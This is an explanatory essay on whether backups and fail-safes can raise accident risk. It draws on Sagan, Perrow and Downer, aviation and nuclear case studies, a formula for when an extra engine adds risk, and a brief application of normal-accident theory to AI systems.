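# How Backups and Fail-Safes Can Raise the Risk of Accidents

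## What backups and fail-safes do, and how they are said to backfire

Redundancy means having more than one unit able to do a job, so that another carries on if one fails. A fail-safe is a device or design meant to put a system into a safe state when something goes wrong. Defence in depth combines several layers of protection so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Designers of aircraft, power stations, chemical plants and computer networks use all three to make accidents rarer, and they usually succeed. But since the 1980s, some sociologists, political scientists and engineers have argued that safeguards often provide less protection than their designers calculate, and that a few cause accidents that would not otherwise have happened. Most of the theory comes from aviation, nuclear power and psychology. Researchers have recently begun to test it on AI models and the people who supervise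 them.

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* illustrates redundancy with a car's brakes, an example taken from the political scientist Jonathan Bendor. A car has two brake circuits, and either can stop it alone. If each circuit fails one time in ten, an unrealistically high rate that keeps the arithmetic easy, both fail together one time in a hundred. A third circuit lowers the chance of having no brakes to one in a thousand.

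A nuclear power station has all three kinds of protection. Its emergency shutdown system is a fail-safe that stays inactive until the plant drifts towards danger, then stops the chain reaction. In many reactors, electromagnets hold neutron-absorbing rods above the core, so the rods drop if the power fails. The core stays hot after shutdown and still needs cooling, so the station also has backup generators that start if the outside electricity supply fails. These generators are redundant units, but unlike a car's brake circuits, they don't all work all the time. A containment building surrounds the reactor to hold in radioactive material if the other measures fail. Together, these layers form a defence in depth.

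### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

People kept spares long before anyone had a theory of them. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, a study of how aviation regulators use redundancy, traces the theory to the mathematician John von Neumann, who was working out how to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, proposed changing how the parts were arranged instead of improving each one, which was the usual remedy. In the simplest version, three identical machines receive the same data, and the system accepts any answer that at least two of them give.

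Suppose each machine errs with probability η. The vote goes wrong only if two or three machines err at once, which happens with probability 3η² − 2η³. If each machine errs once in a hundred runs, the majority errs about three times in 10,000, less than a thirtieth as often as a single machine.

The device that counts the three machines' votes can also fail. If it fails with probability ε, and each machine is wrong with probability η, the final answer is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). That probability never falls below ε, however reliable the machines are. Von Neumann also showed that once ε reaches one in six, voting cannot improve on a single machine.

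To get under that floor, von Neumann replaced every wire in the machine with a bundle of wires. The bundle counted as a "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carried the signal and as a "no" if at most 7% did. With parts that fail once in 200 operations, he estimated that a bundle of 1,000 wires would malfunction 2.7% of the time, and a bundle of 10,000 less than one time in a billion. A computer with 2,500 tubes would have needed everything in it multiplied 14,000 times to run for eight hours between errors. Von Neumann called the method impractical for the technology of his day, but he had shown that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts.

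The proof depends on independent failures, meaning that one unit's failure does not change the probability that another fails. Von Neumann assumed that each part misfires independently of all the others, but he called it "a good deal more realistic" to assume that malfunctions depend on one another and on the state of the network. His formula for the majority vote requires the three inputs to err independently and to agree whenever nothing is wrong. Without those conditions, the best he could guarantee was an error rate no higher than ε + 3η, which is worse than the guarantee for a single input with no vote.

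### Multiplying small numbers

When any one unit can do the whole job, as with brake circuits, the system needs no vote. If the units fail independently, multiplying their failure probabilities gives the probability that all of them fail. In the standard example, which Downer gives, a unit fails once in 10,000 uses, a probability of 0.0001. Two such units fail together with probability 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or once in 100 million uses. The second unit makes failure 10,000 times rarer, and engineers can calculate this without testing the pair.

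That last point matters a great deal to regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration expects each safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a system that just meets this standard has about a one-in-ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft contains many such systems. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can run a component for that long to see whether it breaks.

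When a failure rate is too low to measure in tests, engineers can calculate it by multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant units. If two independent units each have a one-in-32,000 chance of failing in any given hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in a billion. Because 32,000 hours is less than four years, a manufacturer can measure the failure rate of a single unit within months by running a few dozen units side by side. Downer argues that redundancy makes machines reliable, but that much of its importance comes from letting engineers show on paper a reliability that no laboratory could demonstrate.

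The problem with this workaround is that engineers have to know the units are independent. Two brake circuits with separate pipes are not independent if the same mechanic fills both with the wrong fluid. Engineers could test the two units as a pair and count how often they fail together, but Downer observes that this would require the impossibly long test they were trying to avoid. Littlewood and Strigini also found that the simple calculations cover parts that wear out or break but ignore design mistakes, which identical units share.

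Reliability requirements have nevertheless risen. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) compared two British reactors in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short look back at their earlier paper. The protection system of Sizewell B had to have a failure probability of one in ten million each time it was called on. The requirement for the proposed UK EPR, some twenty years later, was one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini saw no matching progress in the ability to show that a system meets such a figure before it goes into service.

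Even a slight dependence between two units can make them fail together far more often than calculated. In the earlier example, each unit fails once in 10,000 uses. If one in every hundred of those failures has a cause that also disables the partner, the pair fails together about once in a million uses instead of once in 100 million, so the calculation understated the risk by a factor of a hundred. The second unit is still well worth having, because the pair fails a hundred times less often than one unit alone.

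### Sagan's three ways of backfiring

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States rushed more security forces to its nuclear facilities, and experts urged Congress to add still more. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who had already written about accidents and near-accidents with nuclear weapons, made the best-known case against redundancy in this debate. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) treated the extra guards as an engineer would treat extra components, and warned that such efforts can backfire, "increasing the risks they are designed to reduce".

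He named three ways this can happen. In a common-mode error, the extra unit introduces a fault that disables all the units, as when a newly hired guard turns out to be working for the attackers. In social shirking, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, people do less when they believe others will make up the difference. In overcompensation, more widely known as risk compensation, people who feel better protected take greater risks.

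Common-mode error is an engineering problem, but shirking and overcompensation depend on how people behave. In a passage that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan notes that redundant machines are usually "unaware of each other's existence", whereas guards, inspectors and government agencies know they have colleagues. Adding a third pump does not make the other two work less. Shirking and overcompensation can therefore make a safety calculation wrong even when the hardware behaves exactly as the engineers assumed.

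Sagan's "common-mode error" is also broader than the engineers' term. Engineers use "common-mode failure" or "common-cause failure" to mean the loss of several units to one cause. Sagan's example is an aircraft engine that catches fire and destroys the others, so the failure spreads from one unit to the next. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, classed such events as cascading failures, separate from cases in which something outside the system strikes several units at once. The two need different mathematics and different remedies. For example, a stronger engine casing may stop a cascade, but it doesn't protect the engines from volcanic ash. Yellman also thought that Sagan overstated the pitfalls of redundancy.

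The list omits, or only partly covers, two other problems, which are complexity and over-trust in automation. Every safeguard adds parts that can break, interfere with other parts, or act when there is no danger (a false activation). The sociologist Charles Perrow based a theory of accidents on interactions between parts. Over-trust occurs when a person who is supposed to check a machine starts relying on its output instead of checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. This resembles shirking, except that the person relies on a device rather than a colleague.

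Safeguards may also backfire because workers defeat them. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design writer Don Norman observed that it is the most dedicated workers who do this when a safeguard gets in the way of the job, by propping open a locked door with a waste basket or writing down a password they have to keep changing.

### Less benefit, no benefit and net harm

"Backfire" is a loose word, and much of the dispute over Sagan's article was about how much he had shown. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), a reply in the same issue of the journal, Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security at Harvard, accepted that guards are not like independent components. But he argued that Sagan had proved only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would fail to improve security. Sagan himself did not recommend against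 adding guards. Bunn asked whether the effects were strong enough to greatly reduce the value of another guard, or even make it negative, and found no public data that could answer the question.

His question applies to any safeguard and distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. In the earlier example, one unit fails once in 10,000 uses, and two should fail together once in 100 million.

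- **Less benefit than calculated** means that the pair fails more often than once in 100 million uses, but still less often than one unit alone.
- **No benefit** means that the pair fails as often as the single unit did, so that the second one is wasted money.
- **Net harm** means that the system has more accidents with the second unit than it would have had without it.

Evidence for one of these claims often does not support the next. Proof that two units do not fail independently shows only that the backup provides less benefit than calculated. A well-documented accident caused by a safeguard does not establish net harm, because the same safeguard may have prevented ten others, and prevented accidents leave few records. To show net harm, an investigator has to weigh the accidents a safeguard causes against those it prevents, either by comparing systems with and without it or by working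 out both probabilities.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, used computer simulation to test which of Sagan's mechanisms could cause net harm. An earlier version of the paper describes a model in which managers hire more guards whenever security seems too low. When the model included common-mode error, in the form of infiltrators among the recruits, security rose at first and then fell. Shirking made the guard force inefficient and worsened the damage from infiltrators. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire, but it left the system more vulnerable to common-mode error. These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions, above all that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows. The mechanisms differ in strength under those assumptions, but the results cannot be used to estimate how often real guard forces have these problems.

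The record of civil aviation is a strong reason not to presume that redundancy does net harm. Redundancy is a main reason airliners are safe. A Boeing 747 has four engines and can fly relatively safely on one, and its airframe has spare load-bearing paths in case part of the structure gives way. Downer, who strongly criticizes the calculations, reports that their critics rarely object to redundancy itself. He finds in the accident record that failures happen more often than the calculations predict, which means that redundancy helps less than calculated. Net harm is still possible in aviation. Boeing concluded that its 777 was safer with two engines than it would have been with more. But that finding was about one kind of engine on one aircraft, and anyone who says that a safeguard makes things worse has to show it in the same way, case by case.

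## How safety devices add complexity and failures of their own

In March 1979 the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, stopped working. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their water. As pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to lower it, then stuck open, and cooling water drained away for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had shut because a light in the control room had gone out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the command to shut. Other readings led the operators to believe that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

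None of these faults was remarkable on its own, and several involved safety equipment. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow built his theory on this accident, arguing that some systems will eventually produce accidents like it, however well people run them. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they happen often.

### Complexity and tight coupling

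Perrow's theory depends on two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can readily see. In a nuclear plant, for example, one pipe may serve several purposes, and operators have to infer what is happening inside the reactor from indirect readings. On an assembly line, by contrast, a fault at one station holds up the next, and everyone can see where the trouble is. The second property is tight coupling, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack or time to intervene.

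*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) applies Perrow's theory to AI and illustrates the two properties with his examples. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone else can take the class if a professor cannot teach. A railway is tightly coupled, but its parts mostly interact in a simple, expected order. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

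People can usually manage complexity or tight coupling alone. They can deal with surprises if they have time to work out what has happened, and they can respond quickly if they have rehearsed the likely failures. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, operators have to respond to unforeseen events before they understand them. Perrow thought that organisations could not easily solve this problem through training, because staff on the spot need freedom to improvise when a system is complex but must follow fixed procedures immediately when it is tightly coupled. It is hard to demand both from the same people.

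A new safety device can make a system more complex, because it is itself a part and usually needs other parts to run it. In Downer's example of an airliner that loses an engine, an electronic supervisor has to sense the failure, cut off the fuel, adjust the rudder and make up for the missing thrust. Each of these functions needs sensors and controls that can also fail. Perrow similarly suggested that the Space Shuttle's many backups made its workings mysterious even to its designers.

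The number of pairs of parts that could interact grows faster than the number of parts. A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the parts from ten to twenty more than quadruples the pairs, from 45 to 190. Adding one part to a system of n parts creates n new pairs, so the same device adds more possible interactions to a large system than to a small one. A modern airliner has over a million parts, and therefore about 500 billion pairs.

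The formula is only a rough guide to complexity. It overcounts because most pairs of parts never affect each other (a reading light has no influence on the landing gear), and engineers separate parts physically and electrically to keep it that way. It also misses some failures, which need three or more parts to go wrong in a particular order, and ten parts form 120 groups of three. How a safeguard connects to the rest of the system therefore matters more than how many parts it adds.

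### A safety plate that blocked the coolant

Sometimes a safety device itself causes damage. The Enrico Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan was cooled by liquid sodium. Lochbaum (2016) writes in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that late in the design, someone worried that fuel from a melting core might collect at the bottom of the reactor vessel and restart the chain reaction there. Engineers therefore installed a metal cone to spread out any molten fuel, and covered the cone with six thin plates of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point.

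In June 1966, sensors showed that the sodium leaving some fuel assemblies was 20 to 25% hotter than the rest. By August the difference was 40 to 47%. Workers suspected the sensors were faulty and moved four assemblies to different positions to test this. They restarted the reactor on October 4. The next day, at about 15% power, radiation alarms went off and the operators shut the reactor down.

Two of the zirconium plates had come loose, and the flowing sodium had carried them upwards. Calculations and experiments after the accident indicated that the debris had blocked about 97% of the coolant flow through two fuel assemblies (Lochbaum, 2013, *Meltdown Proof*). Nearly 40% of one assembly melted, and about a quarter of the other. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official site history, *Fermi*, records no abnormal release of radioactivity. The reactor did not restart for three years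 and nine months.

Fermi 1 is a clear case of net harm, because the plates caused damage and had no benefit. Engineers later concluded that the accident the plates were meant to guard against, a complete loss of coolant flow, was impossible, and they did not replace them. But the accident had little to do with the kind of complexity that interested Perrow, since it happened because a part came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the designers could have avoided the meltdown by asking what would happen if a plate broke free. The plant's other safeguards worked. The radiation monitors raised the alarm and automatically closed dampers in the ventilation ducts.

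### The system that manages the backups

Redundant units usually need something to manage them. If two sensors disagree, a device or a person has to determine which one is wrong and stop using it. An engineer could install a second managing device in case the first one fails, but the two devices might also disagree, and something would then have to choose between them. Each further backup raises the same problem. Von Neumann's vote counter was an early example of a managing device that could fail, and the whole system's error rate could not be lower than the counter's.

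Designers therefore have to trust a single mechanism at some point to manage the other units. According to a 1993 report to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), quoted by Downer, some of these mechanisms "just have to work correctly". Engineers hope to make the manager more reliable by making it simpler than the units it manages, but Downer observes that such systems tend to become complicated themselves. Laboratory tests cannot show that they meet the one-in-a-billion standard. Regulators sometimes avoid this difficulty by not classing the manager as safety-critical, and designers sometimes give its job to the pilot.

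A Boeing 777 showed what can go wrong with a software manager on August 1, 2005, soon after it left Perth for Kuala Lumpur. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traced the event to the unit that told the flight computers how the aircraft was moving. The unit contained six accelerometers, which measure acceleration, and software that excluded any that failed. The failure took four years to develop:

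- In June 2001 accelerometer number 5 failed. Most faulty accelerometers give a reading of zero, but this one gave high readings. The software stopped using it.
- Whenever maintenance staff or crew switched the aircraft's electrical system off and on, the unit restarted. An error in the software meant that it no longer treated number 5 as faulty. A maintenance computer had a record of the fault, but the unit did not check that record when it started.
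- In August 2005 accelerometer number 6 failed. The software correctly excluded it, and brought number 5 back into use.

About a second later, the pilots' displays showed the aircraft close to both its maximum speed and its stalling speed. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed from about 38,000 to 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pushed the nose down, but the automatic throttle added thrust. He tried twice to switch an autopilot back on and had to switch it off each time. He flew back to Perth by hand and landed safely.

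The software error had been there from the start, but in an early version other functions happened to suppress its effect. A revision in December 1998, meant to make the unit easier to repair, removed that protection. Certification tests did not reveal the error because none of them reproduced the full sequence of a high-reading failure, a restart and a second failure. Counting pairs of parts would not have revealed it either, because the danger depended on the order of events.

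Because the unit had spare accelerometers, airlines could also keep flying with a failed one, and Boeing told the investigators that operators decided when to replace such a unit "on an economic basis, not a safety basis". The design was supposed to make contradictory airspeed warnings impossible, so Boeing had given 777 crews no checklist for unreliable airspeed, although it provided one for its other aircraft. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, a paper in NASA's archive, treats the flight as an example of failure masking, in which a system compensates for a fault so well that the fault remains in place.

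The Bureau concluded that a different safeguard prevented a more severe upset. The flight computer compared the unit's readings with those of a separate backup and smoothed out the extreme values. Boeing's analysis during development had indicated that this function was unnecessary, because the readings it guarded against could not occur, but the company kept it. The case shows that redundancy gave less protection than its designers expected, but not that it did net harm, since an aircraft with no spare accelerometer could have lost essential data in flight in 2001.

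### Shutting down the wrong engine

In the accident at Kegworth, in the English Midlands, the pilots rather than an automatic system had to choose which engine to rely on. On January 8, 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing towards Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine. The aircraft shuddered, and the pilots smelled burning. They shut down the right engine, which was working normally. The damaged left engine lost power just short of East Midlands Airport, and the aircraft hit a motorway embankment, killing 47 people.

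Accounts of the cause differ. Downer, following an earlier journal article, writes that somebody had probably miswired the engine warning system. But the official investigation, reported in *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990), found that the wiring was correct and the instruments worked. The vibration gauge for the left engine would have reached the top of its scale within about two seconds of the breakage, and it stayed there for about three minutes without either pilot noticing.

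Trimble attributed the mistake to how quickly the pilots acted. The captain gave the order to throttle back 19 seconds after the vibration began, before either man had clear evidence of which engine was at fault. To throttle back the right engine, they disconnected the automatic throttle, which probably stopped the left engine from surging. The shuddering ceased, and the pilots mistakenly concluded that they had throttled back the faulty engine. Three cabin attendants and many passengers had seen flames or sparks from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots.

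The gauges may still have contributed. Their pointers were small and easy to overlook, and Trimble thought a visual warning of excessive vibration would probably have prevented the error. The captain also seems to have distrusted vibration gauges because older models had been unreliable. Boeing had not told him in training how much better the new ones were.

The Los Angeles Times' *Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine in British Crash, Probers Find* reports that immediately after the crash, officials believed both engines had failed, against odds of several million to one. Such odds come from multiplying the failure rates of two engines, which leaves out the chance that someone will switch off the good one. That chance is not negligible. The FAA's *British Midland Flight 92, G-OBME* cites a 1993 industry report that counted about three accidents a year worldwide in which crews responded wrongly to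 an engine problem. A second engine is still a great benefit, but its value depends on the crew shutting down the right one when an engine fails.

### False alarms

The captain's distrust of vibration gauges points to another problem with safety devices. A warning system can fail to sound when there is danger, but it can also give false alarms, and people who have heard many of them may ignore a real one. Extra sensors make it harder to balance these two risks. If any one sensor can set off the alarm, false alarms become more common, but if several must detect a problem first, the system is more likely to miss a real danger.

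A false alarm is most dangerous when responding to it would be disastrous. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examines the system meant to warn the United States of a Soviet nuclear attack. On November 9, 1979, data from a training exercise got into the system's live computers, and screens at several command posts showed a large missile attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false counts of incoming missiles. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

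Sagan also described how a backup to the warning system might have caused a false alarm. During the 1960s the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. If the base stopped communicating, the crew could look down and report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 a B-52 on this duty, with four hydrogen bombs on board, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. There was no nuclear explosion, but one could have destroyed both the radar and the bomber, and commanders might have taken the silence as a sign of an attack.

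Downer summarizes Sagan's finding by saying that false indications from safety devices and backups "nearly triggered nuclear wars". No false alarm led to a launch, so how near they came is a matter of judgement. But the incidents show that a warning system creates a danger that would not exist without it. Whether warning systems do more harm than good depends on what the two governments would have done without them, which nobody can observe. Redundancy also helped in 1979 and 1980, when separate sensors exposed the false alarms.

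### Organisations that run complex systems safely

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that avoided accidents. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts (1987) examined flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck. Serious accidents were rare, although by Perrow's reasoning such work should be very dangerous. The researchers called such workplaces high-reliability organisations.

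They credited redundancy with much of this success. On a carrier, several people watch each landing, and even a junior sailor can stop one. Downer notes that Rochlin and his colleagues wrote scornfully of managers who cut redundancy for efficiency. They replied to Perrow that organisations can keep a complex, tightly coupled system safe through constant training, open reporting of mistakes and overlapping human checks, as they had seen happen every day.

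The two positions are hard to test against each other. Perrow predicted that accidents would happen eventually, and a long safe period does not contradict that. Supporters of high-reliability theory can explain any accident by saying that the organisation had let its standards slip. Sagan tried to get round this by studying American nuclear weapons, a case that ought to have favoured high-reliability theory because the weapons had never exploded by accident and the military had spent heavily on safeguards. He found so many close calls in the records that he judged Perrow's theory the better guide. But in each close call something stopped the accident, so the same records can support either side.

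Perrow's concepts of interactive complexity and tight coupling are also difficult to measure. Neither has an agreed unit, and Perrow placed industries on his chart by judgement. After an accident, investigators can nearly always find an interaction that nobody expected, so they may call the system complex just because it failed. Without measuring complexity and coupling beforehand, engineers cannot use the theory to predict whether a particular safeguard will add more danger than it removes. They can still use it to identify questions that a reliability calculation leaves out, such as which other parts of the system a new device affects.

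### Applying the theory to AI

Bianchi and colleagues argue that Perrow's theory applies to AI and that a normal accident there is only a matter of time. They illustrate complexity by comparing older and newer translation software. Older programs worked in separate steps, and developers could check each step's output before an error spread. A modern system does the whole job in a single neural network, which has no such checkpoints and is hard to interpret. Their examples of coupling are programs that pass one model's output to another, and the use of one model's output as the reward signal for training the next.

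They add two properties to Perrow's list. The first is availability. Few people can build a nuclear reactor, but anyone with an ordinary computer can run many AI models, so failures can start in far more places. The second is incompleteness, meaning that developers release models that work only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

Their essay also shows how loosely Perrow's terms can be applied. They write in the introduction that AI systems fulfil his criteria "exactly", but on the next page that current models "are not tightly coupled", because few systems connect one model to another. They were writing in January 2023, before teams of linked AI agents were common, and coupling has since increased, as they predicted. But they placed AI on Perrow's chart by judgement, as he had placed railways and universities, and did not measure how often AI systems fail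 as the number of parts grows.

They suggest that if a language model could operate a car's brakes and steering, the user should have to approve each operation on a confirmation screen. This safeguard would loosen the coupling, because a mistaken command would no longer take effect at once. But it would also add a part to the system, and its value would depend on whether the user reads the screen before approving.

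More recent work still uses the theory to interpret AI development. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) combines Perrow's claim that catastrophic failure is built into complex, tightly coupled systems with the idea that organisations gradually accept unsafe practices when nothing bad happens, and argues that this is now happening in AI development. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a model's accuracy, draws on systems safety, an engineering discipline more hopeful than Perrow. Its practitioners look for system states that lead to accidents, then redesign the system to remove those states or recover from them. The paper argues that many AI developers instead confuse making a model work better with making it safe.

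These arguments rely on analogy and do not establish that extra safeguards make AI systems less safe. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same model the same tasks with different numbers of monitors, filters and backup models, then counting the accidents that each addition prevented and caused.

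## Calculating when one more backup raises the risk

A short formula can show when adding a backup engine to an aircraft does more harm than good. An extra engine can keep the aircraft flying when the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and bring the aircraft down.

Downer illustrates the problem with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, an unrealistically high rate. One failure in ten destroys the aircraft, and the engines otherwise fail independently. Under these assumptions, an aircraft with four engines is more likely to crash than one with two.

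### The engine formula

Let p be the probability that an engine fails during a flight, and c the share of failures that destroy the aircraft. Any one engine then destroys the aircraft with probability cp, and simply stops with probability (1 − c)p. An aircraft with n engines is lost with probability

1 − (1 − cp)ⁿ + ((1 − c)p)ⁿ

The expression (1 − cp)ⁿ is the chance that none of the engines destroys the aircraft, so 1 − (1 − cp)ⁿ is the chance that at least one does, which grows with every engine added. The remaining part, ((1 − c)p)ⁿ, is the chance that every engine simply stops, leaving the aircraft without power, and it shrinks very quickly as engines are added. The two outcomes cannot happen on the same flight, so the total risk is the sum of their probabilities.

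The table gives the results for Downer's aircraft. The last column uses the same one-in-ten failure rate and Sagan's assumption that 40% of engine failures also disable all the other engines.

| Engines | An engine destroys the aircraft (c = 10%) | All engines stop (c = 10%) | Total risk (c = 10%) | Total risk (c = 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 8.2% |
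| 3 | 3.0% | 0.07% | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.007% | 3.9% | 15.1% |

Two engines are the safest choice in both cases. On Downer's aircraft, the second engine removes most of the danger of losing all power, so a third can remove little more, but it still adds its full one-in-a-hundred chance of an explosion. Four engines are still much safer than one on that aircraft, but with Sagan's assumption, three are worse than one.

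### When another engine does harm

Write q for (1 − c)p, the chance that an engine simply stops. Subtracting the risk with n engines from the risk with n + 1 shows that another engine does harm when

cp(1 − cp)ⁿ > qⁿ(1 − q)

The left side is the chance that the new engine destroys an aircraft that the others would not have destroyed. The right side is the chance that all the others stop and the new one either keeps running or explodes. The case where the others all stop and the new engine explodes is counted on both sides and cancels out, because the aircraft would have been lost anyway. For a third engine on Downer's aircraft, the left side is 0.98% and the right side is 0.74%, so the third engine raises the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point.

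For a second engine, n is 1 and the condition becomes cp(1 − cp) > q(1 − q), which can be rearranged as (cp − q)(1 − p) > 0. For any p below 1, this is true only when cp > q, or c > ½. A second engine therefore raises the risk only if more than half of all engine failures destroy the aircraft.

Few machines fail that violently, but a failure can also be fatal if the pilot doesn't respond correctly. When one engine of a small twin-engine plane stops, the other pushes the plane to one side, and the pilot has to correct this quickly. Business Jet Traveler reports that single-engine turboprops are no more likely to have an accident caused by engine failure than multi-engine turboprops. The two groups may differ in age, pilots and type of flying, so the comparison may not be fair. If it is, the second engine hasn't lowered the risk of these accidents, though it hasn't raised it overall either.

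The condition for a third engine to raise the risk is much easier to meet. When p is small, it is roughly c > p. If each engine fails once in 10,000 flights, a third raises the risk if more than about one failure in 10,000 destroys the aircraft. Making engines more reliable therefore weakens the case for a third, unless the share of failures that destroy the aircraft also falls. Two reliable engines hardly ever stop on the same flight, so a third would rarely be needed.

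### Why Boeing gave the 777 two engines

When Boeing developed the 777 around 1990, most aircraft on the longest ocean routes had three or four engines. US rules normally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, in case one engine failed. Airlines needed special approval, known as ETOPS, to fly them farther. Boeing wanted the 777 to have that approval from its first day in service.

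*Extended Range Twin Engine Operation*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, summarizes Boeing's case from a 1990 position paper. Boeing used a NASA study of 513 jet accidents between 1966 and 1976, 55 of which began with an engine problem. In 41 of those 55, the engine had an uncontained failure, meaning that broken parts burst through its casing and damaged the aircraft. Every extra engine adds to this risk. Boeing put the chance of such an accident at about two in ten million for all jets combined, and considerably lower for twin-engine jets.

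An extra engine protects mainly against the independent failure of all the others. Boeing estimated the chance of such an accident while a plane is far from an airport at between one in 100 million and one in a billion. It found only two such accidents in the first 30 years of jet travel, both involving four-engine aircraft. By these estimates, a third engine would increase the larger risk while reducing one that was already tiny.

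In the formula, c is the share of all engine failures that destroy the aircraft. The 41 accidents out of 55 don't measure this. They show that three-quarters of engine-related accidents involved an uncontained failure, but most engine failures end in a safe landing and never appear in a list of accidents. If c were 75%, the formula would make the 777 safer with one engine than with two.

The same paper reached the opposite conclusion about older aircraft with piston engines. Large piston engines failed far more often than small ones. A 3,500-horsepower engine was nearly nine times as likely to fail as a 1,000-horsepower one, so an aircraft that needed 6,000 horsepower was safer with four small engines than with two large ones. From 1946 to 1952, airliners with two piston engines had 1.86 times as many engine-related accidents, relative to their use, as those with four. The simple formula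 doesn't account for this because it uses the same p regardless of the number of engines. It fits jets better, because Boeing found no link between a jet engine's size and its failure rate.

In The Seattle Times' *Boeing's 777 Will Be Tops When It Comes To Etops* (1993), two Boeing managers defended the 777 by writing that no twin-engine jetliner had ever had an accident after shutting down one engine and then losing the other. This was literally wrong, because in the Kegworth crash four years earlier the pilots had shut down a healthy engine and then lost the damaged one. The managers probably meant two independent breakdowns, and their evidence on that was good. In more than 312,000 long-range flights by the Boeing 767, an engine had shut down far from an airport only 15 times, and every aircraft landed safely. But c also has to include failures that become fatal because of a crew's mistakes,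 as at Kegworth. In Boeing's own figures, these were the next largest cause of engine-related accidents after uncontained failures.

Airbus, which was selling a four-engine rival, raised a different objection. According to Flight International, it argued that a twin flying between the North Pole and northern Siberia would have to divert at once if an engine shut down, whereas a four-engine aircraft could carry on if that was safer. The formula ignores this difference because it treats an aircraft with one working engine as no worse off than an aircraft with three. Both companies' points are sound, though each had aircraft to sell, and the FAA accepted part of each. Its *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) acknowledges that extra engines make a diversion safer, but allows twins to fly very long routes if their engines are reliable enough.

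Boeing's choice applied to engines, not to backups in general. To be approved for long ocean flights, a twin-engine aircraft needed at least three independent electrical generators, and its cargo-hold fire protection had to last through the longest permitted diversion. A generator is much less likely than a jet engine to destroy the aircraft when it fails, so the calculation for a third generator gives a different result.

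### Yellman's objection

Sagan cited Boeing's decision as evidence that redundancy can backfire. In his 2006 reply, Yellman objected that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls, and used the service record of jet engines on large airliners to illustrate how failures are related. He was not defending the simple multiplication of failure rates, and Yellman (1998) had already warned in *Redundancy Killers* that related failures could remove much of the safety that backups seem to provide. He preferred to work through the possible sequences of events, including those in which one failure leads to another. He thought this usually handled related failures better than the standard fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that could produce an accident.

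The formula lets Sagan's critics challenge a specific number, his 40% for c. With p at one in ten, a third engine does harm whenever c is above about 8%, so his point about the third engine holds well below 40%. He did need a high figure to make three engines look worse than one, and the record of real engines does not support it. The FAA's *CAAM Uncontained Disk Guidance* (2022) covers failures in which the heavy spinning disks that hold an engine's blades broke up and burst out of the engine. These are among the most violent engine failures, yet only 6 of 61 reached the two worst levels of harm, which cover deaths or serious injuries, the loss of the aircraft, and a lasting loss of all power in flight. Most engine failures involve no broken disk.

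More recent data give a rough estimate of c. The FAA and Aerospace Industries Association's *3rd Technical Report On Propulsion System…* (2017) counted 42 events at the two worst levels in 313.5 million flights by modern jets between 2001 and 2012. Only three were uncontained failures. Suppose that, on average, those flights lasted two hours on two engines, and each engine shut down once every 50,000 hours, the FAA's target for long-range twins. There would then have been about 25,000 shutdowns, and c would be about one in 8,000. The chance of a given engine failing on any one flight, p, would be one in 25,000.

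On these figures c is about three times p, so a third engine would still do net harm, though very little. Over the twelve years it would have caused one or two more severe events. It would have prevented half a crash on average, and probably less, because an aircraft that loses one engine can often land before the other fails. This estimate is imprecise because it relies on only three events and a guessed flight length. A second engine is well worth having, because c is far below a half.

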